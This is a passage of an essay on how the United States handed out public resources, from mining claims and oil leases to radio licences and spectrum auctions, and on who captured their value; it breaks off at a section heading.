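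The patent also mattered less than the cheque suggested, because Barrick could have mined the same gold on unpatented claims without paying a royalty. The patent's benefit was protection against future changes in the law, since a royalty on federal minerals would not apply to gold that the government had already sold. This helps explain why companies hurried to get patents. The Los Angeles Times' *Every Mine a Gold Mine* (1994) reported about 612 patent applications pending while Congress debated reform.

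In 1986 Franco-Nevada, a Toronto company, paid about $2 million for a private royalty on part of the Goldstrike mine property, and it has since earned many times that. The mine was profitable enough to pay a royalty, but the public did not receive it.

### Patents stopped, royalties blocked

In 1994 the House wanted to end patents and charge an 8% royalty, while the Senate wanted to keep patents at a higher price and charge a 2% royalty. The industry preferred the Senate bill. The two chambers never agreed, but that autumn Congress used a spending bill to stop the Interior Department from accepting new patent applications. Taxpayers for Common Sense's *The Claim-Patent System* reported around 2007 that Congress had renewed the ban every year, and the ban is still in place.

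Applicants who had already met the requirements could still get their patents. The U.S. Department of the Interior later counted 39 patents that Babbitt had signed since 1993, covering minerals worth nearly $15 billion. One buyer paid $50 for 20 acres in Montana containing clay worth about $2 million.

The ban saves the land but raises no money. In 2007 the House passed a royalty of 8% on new mines and 4% on existing ones, but it never got a vote in the Senate, where the majority leader, Harry Reid, was a miner's son from Nevada. Democrats dropped a similar royalty from their 2021 budget bill after Senator Catherine Cortez Masto, also of Nevada, opposed it.

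The mining industry has some good arguments against a royalty on gross sales. If a ton of ore sells for $100 and costs $95 to produce, an 8% royalty turns a $5 profit into a $3 loss, and the ore stays in the ground. A charge on profits avoids this problem, and Nevada already taxes the net proceeds of its mines. The state can also tax patented mines, which a federal royalty would miss.

The mining companies also say that investors need secure claims. Struhsacker (2025) told a House subcommittee that thirty years of threats to that security had helped to weaken American mining. Claims can be secure without being free, though, and the law already allows Congress to change their terms. In *United States v. Locke* (1985), the Supreme Court upheld a filing rule that Congress had imposed on existing claims, and a Nevada family lost ten gravel claims because it filed a day late.

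Politics explains the failure better. *The Last Great Giveaway*, a 1994 article, cites an official estimate that companies were mining $1.2 billion of hardrock minerals a year from federal land. An 8% royalty would have raised at most $96 million a year, which most voters would not have noticed but the companies had good reason to fight. The sums are uncertain because, as the Congressional Research Service notes, data on production from federal land are lacking. The government has had little reason to measure production because it collects no royalty. A 2019 bill would have made companies report it.

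The bills that have advanced recently would give miners more land to use. In 2022 a federal appeals court ruled, in a case about the Rosemont copper mine in Arizona, that a company could not rely on mining claims to dump waste on land without valuable minerals. A bill to undo the ruling passed the House in December 2025, according to Congress Docket, a bill-tracking site. In return, Senator Martin Heinrich of New Mexico wanted a $400 annual fee to clean up abandoned mines. Axios' *ENR-approved mining bill could lead to wider deal* (2025) reported that the clean-up fund held about $20 million, while billions were needed.

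On December 3, 2026, the President signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (White House, *Congressional Bill H.R. 2347 Signed into Law*, 2026), a broader permitting law meant to speed up energy and mining projects. The Senate bill of the same name, introduced in September, had sections on waste sites for hardrock mines and on geothermal royalties, but none on a hardrock royalty. Sheehan's *Split Vote* (2026) reports that Cortez Masto voted against the package even though it contained several of her own bills.

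### How oil left the claims system

The law at first treated oil like gold. Congress confirmed in 1897 that people could claim oil land under the rules for gravel deposits, at 20 acres each or 160 acres for a group of eight.

The mining rules suited oil badly. A miner could make a discovery with a pan, but an oil prospector had to drill, often for months, and had no full right to the land until the well struck oil. Oil moves underground, and courts applied the rule of capture to it, so a landowner could keep oil that had drained from under a neighbour's land. Neighbours therefore raced to drill, and overproduction drove down the price.

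By 1909 the navy was beginning to switch its ships from coal to oil. The director of the Geological Survey warned that private claimants would soon own all the public oil land in California, and that the government would have to buy back oil it had practically given away. On September 27, President Taft withdrew about three million acres in California and Wyoming from further claims. He was not sure he had the power to do this, and asked Congress to confirm it. In 1910 Congress authorised future withdrawals, while protecting people who were already actively drilling. It also left withdrawn land open to claims for other minerals, including metals.

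In March 1910 a group of prospectors ignored the order and entered 160 acres of withdrawn land in Wyoming. They struck oil and transferred their interest to the Midwest Oil Company. The government sued to recover the land and the value of some 50,000 barrels. The company argued that Congress had declared mineral land open and that a president could not close it.

The Supreme Court ruled for the government in 1915, by five votes to three. Justice Lamar pointed to at least 252 earlier orders in which presidents had reserved public land without clear statutory authority. Congress had known about these orders and had not objected, which the Court treated as consent. Miners had gained their rights in much the same way, by using the land for years without objection from Congress. The dissenters thought only Congress could decide what to do with public land.

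### What the oil claimants received

The ruling left many companies pumping oil from land they probably did not own. Congress settled with them in the Mineral Leasing Act of 1920. An operator who had claimed withdrawn land before July 1910 and found oil there could exchange the claim for a twenty-year lease at a royalty of at least 12.5%. The operator had to give up the claim within six months and pay the government one-eighth of the value of all the oil already taken. On naval reserves, the offer covered only producing wells.

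The offer was generous. An operator who had taken $1 million of oil from withdrawn land could have lost the land and faced a claim for most of the money. Under the Act, the operator paid $125,000 and kept drilling. In Calabresi and Melamed's terms, Congress let the trespassers pay a fixed price after the fact, and the public gave up seven-eighths of the past oil in return for a share of the future oil.

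Claims that were valid when the Act passed could still go forward under the old law, and a few lasted for decades. In 1986 the government sold about 82,000 acres of old oil shale claims in Colorado for $2.50 an acre. Within weeks some of the buyers resold 17,000 acres for $37 million.

Outside known oil fields, the Act allowed prospectors to explore up to 2,560 acres under a permit. It still rewarded being first, because a prospector who found oil could lease a quarter of the area at a royalty of only 5% and had priority to lease the rest at 12.5% or more. In known fields, companies had to bid for leases. Congress replaced the permits with leases in 1935, and the usual royalty on new onshore leases then stayed at 12.5% for most of a century. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 raised it to 16.67%, which adds about $4.2 million in royalties on $100 million of oil. Congress put it back to 12.5%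 in July 2025.

A lease generally keeps the rate in its contract, so the 2025 cut helped companies signing new leases but not those that had already signed at the higher rate. But an official who chooses the leaseholder can take a bribe, as Interior Secretary Albert Fall did in the 1920s for secret leases of naval reserves, including Teapot Dome in Wyoming. The Supreme Court cancelled those leases in 1927.

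### Why the two minerals parted

Timing explains some of the difference. Congress wrote the gold rules after eighteen years of mining, when towns and companies depended on the claims, but Taft closed the oil land while many claimants were still drilling and had no settled rights to lose. In 1920 Congress could have leased new gold and copper claims while letting existing holders keep theirs, as it did for oil, coal, phosphate and sodium. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Mining Industry and the Rosemont Decision* lists all four among the minerals that carry federal royalties.

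The government's own need for oil clearly prompted the withdrawal, but that need does not explain the leasing of phosphate, which the navy did not use as fuel. Uranium is a stronger counterexample. After 1945 the government wanted uranium as badly as it had ever wanted oil, yet it let people stake claims under the 1872 Act and paid bonuses to encourage prospecting. A government that needs a mineral may restrict claims to save the supply or encourage them to get more of it.

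The claimants' political power explains less than it seems to about why oil was leased and hardrock minerals were not. Western senators backed both hardrock miners and oil operators, and they held up oil leasing for a decade. They gave way partly because the 1920 Act sent 37.5% of the royalties to the states where the oil came from, and most of the rest to irrigation projects in the West. No similar bargain has persuaded the hardrock states, although leasing can work for metals. Lead miners hold leases and pay royalties on some federal land acquired from private owners, including forests in Missouri. Bloomberg Government's *Hardrock Mining Bill From Senate GOP Aims to Boost Production* (2026) describes a Republican proposal to extend hardrock leasing to all such land.

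The withdrawal probably mattered most, because it changed what would happen if Congress did nothing. After 1909 no one could stake a new claim on the withdrawn oil land, and companies already there risked losing their wells. They needed a new law and were willing to pay a royalty to get one. Hardrock miners lose nothing when a reform bill fails, since they can go on mining without paying a royalty. The patent ban has held for three decades partly because companies that want title now have to persuade Congress to act. A 2025 House bill would bring in leases and a royalty for hardrock minerals, and its first operative section would close public land to new claims, according to the contents listed on Congress.wiki.

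## Radio frequencies before and after the Radio Act of 1927

The first radio broadcasters, like the first oil companies on public land, took a resource under a law Congress had written for something else. The Radio Act of 1912 dealt with ships and telegraph operators. It required anyone who transmitted across state lines to have a free licence from the Secretary of Commerce, but the licence did not give its holder sole use of a wavelength. The government kept the wavelengths between 600 and 1,600 metres, and private stations could use the rest.

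Stations in the same area interfere with each other if they transmit on the same frequency or on frequencies too close together. (A frequency of 1,000 kilohertz corresponds to a wavelength of 300 metres.) But a frequency does not wear out, and it is free again as soon as a station stops transmitting. A station possessed a frequency only in the sense that it kept transmitting on it and listeners knew to find it there.

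### Hoover's assignments

Commercial broadcasting began in November 1920, when KDKA in Pittsburgh reported the results of the presidential election. By the end of 1922 the country had 576 stations. The Commerce Department, under Herbert Hoover, at first put broadcasters on a single frequency, 833 kilohertz, so stations in the same city had to take turns (Hazlett, 1990, *The Rationality of U.S. Regulation of the Broadcast Spectrum*). Hoover called the situation "simply intolerable" in *The Urgent Need for Radio Legislation* (1923) and asked Congress to release the government's wavelengths.

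Hoover had also begun refusing licences, and a telegraph company he turned away sued him. In *Hoover v. Intercity Radio Co.* (1923), an appeals court ruled that he had to license every qualified applicant, though he could choose the applicant's wavelength and hours. That year he opened about 70 channels and gave the clearest ones to large broadcasters such as AT&T and the Radio Corporation of America (RCA). When the channels filled up, he began withholding licences again despite the ruling. Existing stations kept their channels, and later applicants had to share time or wait.

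A newcomer could also get a channel by buying a station. The Department of Commerce gave out licences for free but treated each one as belonging to the transmitter, so whoever bought the equipment got the channel with it. Two Washington stations, WRC and WCAP, shared a wavelength until WRC bought WCAP's hours. The Chicago Federation of Labor, a trade union body, applied for a free licence and learned in January 1926 that every channel was taken. A lawyer for the American Civil Liberties Union told Congress that buying a channel would have cost the federation $250,000.

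Senator James Couzens of Michigan objected to this trade. He did not mind owners selling their equipment, but he did not think Congress should be "creating a franchise value for the privilege to broadcast".

### The months without rules

The Zenith Radio Corporation had a licence to use one wavelength near Chicago for two hours a week, on Thursday nights, and only when General Electric's Denver station did not want the time. In December 1925 Zenith began broadcasting at other times on a different wavelength, and the government prosecuted. In *United States v. Zenith Radio Corporation* (1926), Judge Wilkerson of the federal district court in Illinois found for the company. He held that Congress had written the regulations into the 1912 Act and had not let the Secretary of Commerce, Herbert Hoover, add to them. He asked what standard Congress had given Hoover for dividing time between Zenith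 and General Electric, if Hoover had that power. He also refused to extend a criminal statute to conduct that it did not plainly forbid.

Hoover could have appealed, since the *Intercity* court had said that he could assign wavelengths and hours. Instead he asked the Justice Department for an opinion, and on July 8, 1926, the acting attorney general agreed with Wilkerson. Stations still needed a licence, but they could now choose their own frequency, power and hours.

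By December about 75 new stations had gone on the air and about as many had switched wavelengths, according to a magazine report that Hazlett quotes. Listeners heard squeals and whistles over their programmes. The trade suffered too. Radio Broadcast, a magazine for enthusiasts, reported that Christmas sales were below normal. But some newcomers gained from the disorder, including the Chicago Federation of Labor, which got its station on the air that summer.

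In September, AT&T sold its New York station WEAF to RCA for $1 million. The parties valued the equipment at $200,000 and the channel at $800,000. Part of the $800,000 probably paid for WEAF's audience, but it was still a great deal of money for a frequency on which any licence holder could now transmit. RCA must have expected Congress or a court to protect existing stations.

### The Oak Leaves ruling

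A court did so within weeks. WGN, the *Chicago Tribune*'s station, broadcast at 990 kilohertz, and the newspaper printed its programmes every day. In September 1926 a rival station moved to a nearby frequency. According to Quimbee's case brief *Tribune Co. v. Oak Leaves Broadcasting Station, Inc*, the defendants were a broadcasting company, an electrical school and a Chicago resident. The Tribune sued in state court, arguing that it had long used the wavelength, spent heavily on the station and taught the public where to find it.

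The defendants replied that a gap of 40 kilohertz was enough and that cheap receivers caused any remaining noise. In November Judge Wilson kept an injunction in place and told them to stay at least 50 kilohertz away. No statute gave WGN a right to its frequency, so he drew on the law of trade names. A shopkeeper can gain a right in a trade name by using it until customers recognise it, and he thought a broadcaster could gain a right in a wavelength in the same way. He also compared wavelengths with water, and California miners had applied his principle that "priority of time creates a superiority in right" to streams.

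The ruling came from a single trial judge and was only provisional, but Radio Broadcast's *The Courts Aid in the Radio Tangle* (1927) welcomed it as recognizing the priority of an established wavelength, and other stations prepared similar suits. If higher courts had agreed, the first stations to build an audience would have owned their frequencies without paying the public for them.

### What Congress did

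Three weeks after the ruling, Congress passed a joint resolution to stop this. The resolution, reprinted in the U.S. Code's *Telegraphs, Telephones, and Radiotelegraphs*, limited broadcasting licences to 90 days. It also barred the government from issuing or renewing any radio licence until the applicant signed a waiver of any right, as against the United States, to a wavelength based on earlier use.

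Congress made the waiver permanent in the *United States Radio Act of 1927*, which became law on February 23. Under the Act, a licence allowed the use of a channel "but not the ownership thereof". Broadcasting licences lasted at most three years, and no holder could transfer a licence without the government's written consent. Existing stations had sixty days to get a new licence. A Federal Radio Commission, with one member from each of five regional zones, would grant licences based on whether they served the "public interest, convenience, or necessity", a phrase Congress did not define.

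Broadcast licenses under the Radio Act of 1927 resembled the oil leases that Congress had created in 1920, except that oil companies paid a royalty and broadcasters paid nothing for their channels.

### Who got the channels

The commission first ordered stations back to the frequencies that Hoover's department had assigned. The broadcast band ran from 550 to 1,500 kilohertz, and the commission required local stations to be 50 kilohertz apart, the same gap that Judge Wilson had chosen. At most 20 stations could therefore transmit at once in any city, and Chicago had more than 40. Extending the band to 2,000 kilohertz would have made room for ten more.

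The large broadcasters opposed a wider band and had voted it down at Hoover's 1925 radio conference. They said listeners would have to buy new receivers. Hazlett answers that people with old sets would have lost nothing, because the alternative was to close the extra stations. The commission refused to widen the band in April 1927, which limited the number of competitors.

When two stations wanted the same frequency and their claims were otherwise equal, the Federal Radio Commission preferred the one with "the longest record of continuous service". It added that this preference gave no station a right against the government. Congress had refused to recognise first possession as ownership, but the commission still used it to choose between applicants.

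Southern members of Congress complained that their region had too few stations, and in 1928 Congress ordered the commission to give the five zones equal service. The commission responded with General Order 40, which took effect that November. The order set aside 40 of the 90 available channels for one high-powered station each at night, when signals in the broadcast band travel hundreds of miles and two powerful stations on one frequency can interfere even if they are several states apart. Nearly 600 other stations had to share the remaining 50 channels, with less power and often for only part of the day. Most stations had to change frequency, but the big established broadcasters received better assignments than they had before.

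The number of educational stations fell from 98 in 1927, about 13% of the total, to 43 in 1933, about 7%. The commission favoured applicants with good equipment, money and continuous service, so a college station often got a crowded channel and poor hours. It then lost listeners, which weakened its next application. Commercial rivals could also apply for its remaining hours, and defending them meant paying for lawyers and engineers in Washington. The commission was only partly responsible. Colleges had received 151 licences by the end of 1924, so many had given up before the Act, and the Depression would have closed some stations under any rules.

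### The dispute over motive

The economist Ronald Coase thought Congress had failed to see that it could define rights in frequencies and sell them. Hazlett disagrees, because senators had heard detailed testimony about the trade in channels and understood what *Oak Leaves* might lead to. In his account, Congress cut off the property rights that judges were starting to recognise because licensing gave politicians influence over a powerful medium and protected the established stations from competition.

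Under *Oak Leaves*, existing stations would have owned their channels outright, but that right would have protected only their own frequencies. Newcomers could still have settled on unused frequencies, which a commission could keep closed. The broadcasters' association had asked for a public-interest test in 1925, before *Zenith*, and had wanted "due consideration" for existing stations.

Hazlett also suspects Hoover of letting the disorder grow to force Congress to act. Hoover did not appeal *Zenith*, refused to arrange a truce although nearly all the broadcasters wanted one, and did not hold his annual radio conference in 1926. These facts give some support to Hazlett's suspicion, but Hoover had been asking Congress for a new law since 1922, and he may just have been tired of enforcing rules that judges kept striking down.

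Moss and Fein (2003), in *Radio Regulation Revisited*, accept much of this history but argue that lawmakers meant what they said about monopoly. Representative Luther Johnson of Texas told the House in 1926 that if a trust bought every newspaper in the country, its opponents could start new ones, but that if it bought the main radio stations, they could not, because the number of channels was limited. Moss and Fein compare a market in frequencies with a market in votes, which might be economically efficient but would still be bad for democracy. They also point to the Act's ban on foreign control of stations, which incumbents had no reason to want because it reduced the number of potential buyers for their stations.

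Moss and Fein are right that hostility to private ownership of frequencies predated the *Oak Leaves* ruling. Senator Robert Howell of Nebraska proposed making broadcasters disclaim any vested rights, and a Senate committee discussed his bill in January 1926, ten months before the ruling. He wanted such claims to surface "now, and not 25 years from now", while Congress could still deal with them. The political economist Charlotte Twight, whom Moss and Fein cite, also argues that Congress was moving towards a law months before *Oak Leaves*. The ruling probably explains why Congress rushed the December resolution.

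The results are harder for Moss and Fein to explain. The Federal Judicial Center's *Early Radio in the Federal Courts* reports that by the end of 1938, 341 of the country's 660 commercial stations belonged to one of three national networks, and that the NBC and CBS stations among them controlled more than 85% of night-time broadcasting power. Moss and Fein reply that regulators may have thought bland networks unlikely to tyrannise anyone.

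In a 2014 sequel to his article, Hazlett points out that Congress re-enacted the entire 1927 Act in 1934. By then lawmakers had watched the commission work for seven years, so they almost certainly knew who was benefiting.

The media historian Robert McChesney reads the same years as a defeat for non-commercial radio. He puts less weight on the 1927 Act, which Congress passed in a hurry, than on General Order 40 and the campaign that followed, in which educators, unions and religious groups tried to win channels back. In 1934 Senators Robert Wagner and Henry Hatfield proposed reserving a quarter of all channels for non-profit stations, and the Senate rejected the proposal 42 to 23. By then commercial stations had audiences, advertisers and allies in Congress, while most had none of these in 1927.

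Fear of monopoly explains why Congress refused to let anyone own a frequency, but not why the commission then gave the best frequencies to the largest stations for free. Hazlett and McChesney explain that better, though they would have wanted very different remedies. Official history has moved some way towards Hazlett's view. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which manages the federal government's own frequencies, acknowledges in *Celebrating America 250* (2026) that broadcasters, courts and regulators were already developing ways to manage interference when Washington took control.

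### Native nations

Everyone in this debate assumed that the choice was between private owners and the federal government. Blackwater, Murtazashvili and Gifford argue in *Decolonizing Dynamic Spectrum Sharing* (2024) that the debate left out the tribes, whose authority over their own land should include the airwaves above it. In their view, the usual history of anarchy, then regulation, then markets describes changes that made little difference on reservations. Federal regulators have held essentially all the authority over the airwaves there since 1927.

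A tribe's claim to spectrum on its reservation rests on sovereignty, so it does not depend on whether the tribe was broadcasting first. The main practical objection is interference, since signals cross reservation boundaries. But signals also cross national borders, and the United States and Canada divided up wavelengths by informal agreement before 1927.

Tribes have gained little so far. In 2020 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which replaced the radio commission in 1934, let tribes in rural areas apply first, for a limited time, for some frequencies over their land. It has not repeated the offer. The DIGITAL Reservations Act would have let tribes manage the frequencies themselves or leave that to the FCC, but Congress did not pass it. Tribes still have no specific claim to the money the government makes from selling licences that cover their land.

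### A licence the government could end

Howell had wanted Congress to settle claims to the airwaves early, and the waiver formally did that. Its first serious test came when WJKS, a small station in Gary, Indiana, applied for 560 kilohertz, which two Chicago stations were sharing. A mortgage company called Nelson Brothers owned one of them and a church owned the other. Illinois had more stations than its quota under the 1928 law and Indiana had fewer, so the commission gave the frequency to WJKS and closed both Chicago stations.

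An appeals court reversed the Federal Radio Commission's decision to close two Chicago stations. *Court Ruling Reverses Commission's Decision* (1932), in the Heinl Radio Business Letter, reported that the judges saw no good reason to close stations that were giving "meritorious service". The following year, in *Federal Radio Commission v. Nelson Bros.*, the Supreme Court sided with the commission, and the owners got no compensation. Chief Justice Hughes held that broadcasters had made their investments subject to the government's power to regulate, which included the power to close stations.

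The Act did require the government to pay a station's owner if the President took over the station in wartime or another emergency. A broadcaster therefore had a protected interest in the transmitter but not in the channel, although in the WEAF sale the channel had been worth four times as much as the equipment.

After *Nelson Bros.*, the government could have taken back channels as licences expired and reassigned them, or charged for them. No buyer could have complained of a broken promise, because every licence holder had signed the waiver. In Calabresi and Melamed's terms, neither a property rule nor a liability rule protected broadcasters from the regulator when their licences expired.

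### How renewal became routine

In practice the FCC almost always renewed licenses. Refusing would take a familiar service away from listeners, with no guarantee that a newcomer would keep its promises, and the owner would fight hard to keep the station. In 1952 Congress also made sales easier by barring the FCC from considering, when it reviewed the sale of a station, whether someone other than the chosen buyer would serve the public better.

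The value of television stations shows how much owners relied on renewal. Using another economist's estimates for 1975, Hazlett puts the annual rent on 492 stations in the better of the two television bands at about $847 million in 1985 dollars, or $1.72 million each. Licences then lasted three years, and at an interest rate of 5%, three years of that rent is worth about $4.7 million. Hazlett values the rent as if it continued forever, which gives $34.4 million per station and $16.9 billion in total. If buyers did the same, almost $30 million of the average licence's value came from the expectation that the government would keep renewing it.

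A rival could still apply for a channel when its licence expired. In 1969 the FCC awarded the Boston television channel held by WHDH, which belonged to the *Herald Traveler* newspaper, to a competing group. The case was unusual because doubts about how WHDH had won its licence went back to the 1950s, but it alarmed station owners across the country. The newspaper lost the station in 1972 and was sold within months.

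The industry asked for protection, and in 1970 the FCC announced that it would renew any station that had given substantial service without comparing it with its challengers. A federal appeals court rejected this policy the next year because the law entitled challengers to a full comparison. The FCC then kept the comparison but gave incumbents extra credit for a good record, which it called a "renewal expectancy". The same court accepted this approach in 1982, in a case about a Florida television station.

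In the 1920s, the commission used long service only to break ties between otherwise equal claims, but it could later outweigh a challenger's advantages, such as owning fewer other stations. Challengers still had some leverage because a comparative hearing could take years and cost a great deal. Some applied mainly in the hope that the incumbent would pay them to withdraw.

In the Telecommunications Act of 1996, Congress ended contests between broadcasters and rival applicants at licence renewal. The FCC must now renew a broadcaster's licence if the station has served the public interest and has not committed serious violations or shown a pattern of abuse. It may consider other applicants only after deciding not to renew. The Act also allowed licences to run for eight years. Broadcasters still do not own their frequencies, but since 1996 an outsider who wants an occupied frequency has usually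 had to buy the station, as in 1925.

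## Spectrum auctions and paying existing users to move

Anyone who bought a radio station also paid for its frequency, but the money went to the previous owner rather than the government. In 1959 Ronald Coase asked why the government did not sell the frequencies itself.

In 1943 the Supreme Court justified government licensing by scarcity, reasoning that the government had to choose the stations because only a limited number could broadcast without interfering with one another. Coase replied that land and labour are also scarce, and people allocate those by price. The Fraser Institute's *Applied Transaction Cost Economics* (2023) quotes his list of rivals for a single frequency, which included the police, a taxi service, an oil company prospecting for oil and a film company keeping in touch with its stars. Coase saw no reason for a commission to rank them when they could bid for the frequency.

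Coase also thought regulators were wrong to aim at minimising interference. Suppose a taxi company could earn an extra $50,000 a year by transmitting at higher power, but the interference would cost a nearby station $30,000. A regulator trying to minimise interference would forbid it. If the company and the station held clear rights that they could trade, the company would pay the station between $30,000 and $50,000, and both would gain. Hazlett, Porter and Smith (2011), in *Radio Spectrum and the Disruptive Clarity of Ronald Coase*, stress that Coase thought both bargaining and regulation had costs, and that people should compare them.

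Before Coase proposed selling channels, a Chicago law student named Leo Herzel suggested in 1951 that the FCC lease them for a stated period to the highest bidder (Medema 2021). Herzel got the idea from a book about how a socialist state could use prices. Under his plan, the public would have collected the rent and could have charged again when each lease ran out.

Neither man persuaded anyone in power. When Coase presented his proposal to the FCC in 1959, he was first asked whether it was "a big joke", according to Reason's *Ronald Coase vs. the Broadcast Monopolists*. *Assigning Property Rights to Radio Spectrum Users* (Hazlett, 1998) lists attempts to charge for frequencies going back to 1927, including a fee bill that passed the House in 1932. The FCC imposed fees on its own authority in the 1970s, but the courts made it refund them. Hazlett again explains the resistance to charging by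 politicians' wish for influence over broadcasters. The First Amendment kept politicians from dictating programmes, but a station with a valuable licence that it had not paid for had good reason to stay on friendly terms with them. If he is right, a service that carried no programmes should have been the first to pay, which is what happened.

### Hearings and lotteries for mobile phones

In 1981 the FCC decided to license two cellular companies in each local market and to reserve one licence for the local telephone company (RCR Wireless' *Cellular licenses*). The FCC later noted that where several telephone companies served the same area, they often settled among themselves and sent in a single application. They then received the licence without a contest.

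For the other licence in the 30 largest markets, the FCC held comparative hearings, in which lawyers and engineers argued over which applicant would serve the public best. These hearings took more than two years. Hearings across all services averaged 720 days, according to the FCC count reported in RCR Wireless's *Spectrum Auctions Work, FCC Tells Congress in 42-Page Report*. Winners paid nothing for the licence and could sell it, so they captured the rent, less what all the applicants had spent on lawyers. Kwerel and Williams, in *Moving toward a Market for Spectrum*, cite an estimate that regulatory delay in starting cellular service cost the economy more than $86 billion, though that covers the whole delay and not just the hearings.

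The FCC was unwilling to hold hearings for the remaining 1,400 or so licences. It asked Congress to permit auctions or lotteries, and Congress allowed only lotteries. From 1984 to 1989 any citizen could enter once per market after showing the technical and financial ability to run a telephone system. Firms called application mills sold the paperwork. Hazlett counts nearly 400,000 applications. New America's *The Art of Spectrum Lobbying* (2007) puts the number at more than 320,000 and describes dentists, lawyers and accountants who pooled their entries in partnerships. One group won the licence for Cape Cod in December 1989 and soon resold it to Southwestern Bell for about $41 million.

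The odds made it worthwhile to enter the lotteries. One batch of 30 licences in mid-sized markets drew about 5,000 applications, or roughly 167 for each licence. If a licence was worth $10 million, an entry was worth about $60,000, far more than the cost of the forms. Hazlett puts the total waste at between $500 million and $1 billion, and says the Treasury lost several times as much. Lotteries took an average of 412 days, and the telephone companies then had to buy the licences at full price from the winners, some of them dentists, before they could build a network.

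According to the RCR Wireless archive, three lottery winners who were disqualified under foreign-ownership rules lobbied Congress, which passed a law ordering the FCC to give them the licences.

### Selling licences from 1994

In 1993, while trying to cut the deficit, Congress let the FCC auction licences for services that charge subscribers. It left out free radio and television and exempted renewals, so existing licence holders kept their licences without paying.

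The first auction opened on July 25, 1994, with ten national paging licences, and raised $617 million in five days. Bidding on all ten stayed open until nobody wanted to raise a bid on any of them. Companies could therefore switch between similar licences, which ended up at similar prices. *Where Do We Go From Here?*, a 1997 study by Bazelon, Beider and Moore for the Congressional Budget Office, reports that the five largest licences sold for $80 million each.

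Auctions took an average of 233 days from application to award. They also drew fewer speculators, since only 30 companies applied for the first large batch of mobile telephone licences. The FCC spent $49 million on its auctions up to 1996, about half of it on reusable systems. Hazlett, Porter and Smith report that by the end of 2008 it had held 73 auctions and collected $52.6 billion. The total passed $200 billion before Congress let the FCC's auction authority lapse in 2023.

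In an auction, the public receives only as much of the rent as competition forces bidders to pay. In that first large mobile sale, the FCC restricted bids from existing cellular companies and let possible rivals join forces beforehand. Bidders' deposits covered only 1.9 times the licences on offer. Spectrum in Chicago, where three strong bidders competed, sold for about $1.05 per resident per megahertz, compared with $0.56 in New York. Bazelon and colleagues say the FCC deliberately gave up some revenue to get more competition among telephone companies later.

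Companies warned that auctions would raise telephone bills. Kwerel and Strack (2001), two FCC officials, answered in *Auctioning Spectrum Rights* that a company's prices depend on demand and competition, not on what it paid for its licence. Operators that had received cellular licences for free charged no less than those that had bought them. This is a strong argument for selling licences, because it means the free ones had enriched their holders without making calls cheaper.

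### Lending television a second channel

By the 1990s most of the useful frequencies already had users. Power companies and railways, for example, ran microwave links on the frequencies that the FCC wanted for new mobile telephones. The FCC set a deadline for negotiation, after which the telephone company could force the older user to move by paying for an equivalent system. The older users could therefore refuse to move until the deadline (a property rule) but were entitled only to compensation after it (a liability rule).

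Television stations were harder to move because broadcasters had more influence. Each station needed a second channel to start digital broadcasts while viewers still had analogue sets. In the Telecommunications Act of 1996, Congress told the FCC that if it issued licences for these channels, existing broadcasters should get them first, and in 1997 the FCC gave every full-power station a second channel for free. Estimates of what these channels would have fetched at auction went as high as $70 billion, and Senator Bob Dole had called the plan corporate welfare.

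But the second channel was a loan, and stations had to give one channel back by the end of 2006 unless fewer than 85% of households in their market could receive digital signals. That test looked likely to keep analogue television going for many years. In 2006 Congress replaced it with a fixed date in 2009, which it later postponed by four months, to June 12. The FCC had already auctioned the returning frequencies in 2008 for about $19 billion.

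Congress had also set aside up to $1.5 billion for coupons towards converter boxes, so that people with old sets could keep watching. The stations received no payment for leaving. Each had used two channels for about a decade and kept a digital one that could carry several programmes at once.

### The incentive auction

In 2012 Congress authorised the FCC to buy channels from television stations so that more of their band could be used for mobile phones. This time the stations had expected to keep their channels for good. They could refuse to sell, but the FCC could still move a station that stayed on the air to a different channel, as long as it covered reasonable moving costs. A property rule therefore protected a broadcaster's right to stay on the air, while only a liability rule protected its frequency.

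The auction began in 2016 with a reverse auction, in which the FCC was the buyer and prices fell. The FCC offered each station an opening price based on how many people the station reached and how many other stations it would interfere with. The highest opening price was $900 million, for WCBS in New York. In each round an owner could accept a lower price or drop out and stay on the air. After each exit, software checked whether each station still bidding could fit into the smaller television band alongside the stations staying on the air. If a station could not, its price stopped falling.

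Suppose a city has three similar stations and room for only one after the change. Their owners would sell for $20 million, $30 million and $50 million. When the FCC's offer falls just below $50 million, the third owner drops out and keeps a station on the one remaining channel. No channel is left for the other two stations, so the FCC has to buy them, and each owner gets about $50 million. The sellers have less reason to overstate the price they would accept, because what they receive depends on when a rival drops out. But the owner who would have sold for $20 million receives about $30 million more than that.

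Telephone companies then bid for the cleared frequencies in an ordinary rising auction, which the FCC called the forward auction. Their bids had to cover the payments to stations, moving costs and the FCC's expenses. The FCC first tried to clear 126 megahertz, but broadcasters wanted $86.4 billion and the telephone companies offered about $23 billion. The FCC reduced its target and ran both auctions again for 114 megahertz and then for 108. At 84 megahertz, the cost of buying stations fell to about $10 billion, and the sale closed in early 2017 with $19.8 billion in bids.

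The FCC paid $10.05 billion to 175 stations. It set aside $1.75 billion to repack the remaining stations, and Congress later added $1 billion. Nearly a thousand of those stations had to change channel by July 2020. About $7.3 billion went to the Treasury to reduce the deficit. Most of the stations that sold stayed on the air by sharing another station's channel or moving to a less desirable frequency. New Jersey's public broadcaster received about $332 million for two licences. Private investors had bought obscure stations before the auction, expecting to sell to the government.

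### Paying satellite companies to hurry

Intelsat, SES and a few other satellite companies used the C-band, from 3.7 to 4.2 gigahertz, to deliver programmes to television stations and cable systems. They had never bid for it, and each could use the whole band alongside the others. At first they proposed to sell part of it directly to telephone companies and keep most of the proceeds. Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana and others objected that the money belonged to taxpayers.

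In 2020 the FCC decided to hold a public auction instead. It told the satellite companies to move their service into the upper part of the band by December 2025 and made the winning bidders pay for new satellites and equipment. It also offered the companies up to $9.7 billion more if they cleared some areas by December 2021 and the rest by December 2023. Intelsat's share was about $4.9 billion and SES's about $4 billion. The auction raised $81 billion, not counting the bidders' payments to the satellite companies.

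Much of the case for the bonus is that it made the licences usable sooner. At an interest rate of 5%, getting $81 billion worth of licences two years sooner is worth about $7.5 billion, and the 2021 deadline brought some of them forward by four years. So the satellite companies probably received most of the value of moving early. Bidders must have lowered their offers to allow for the bonus, so the public paid for it through lower auction revenue.

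### Whether the public pays twice

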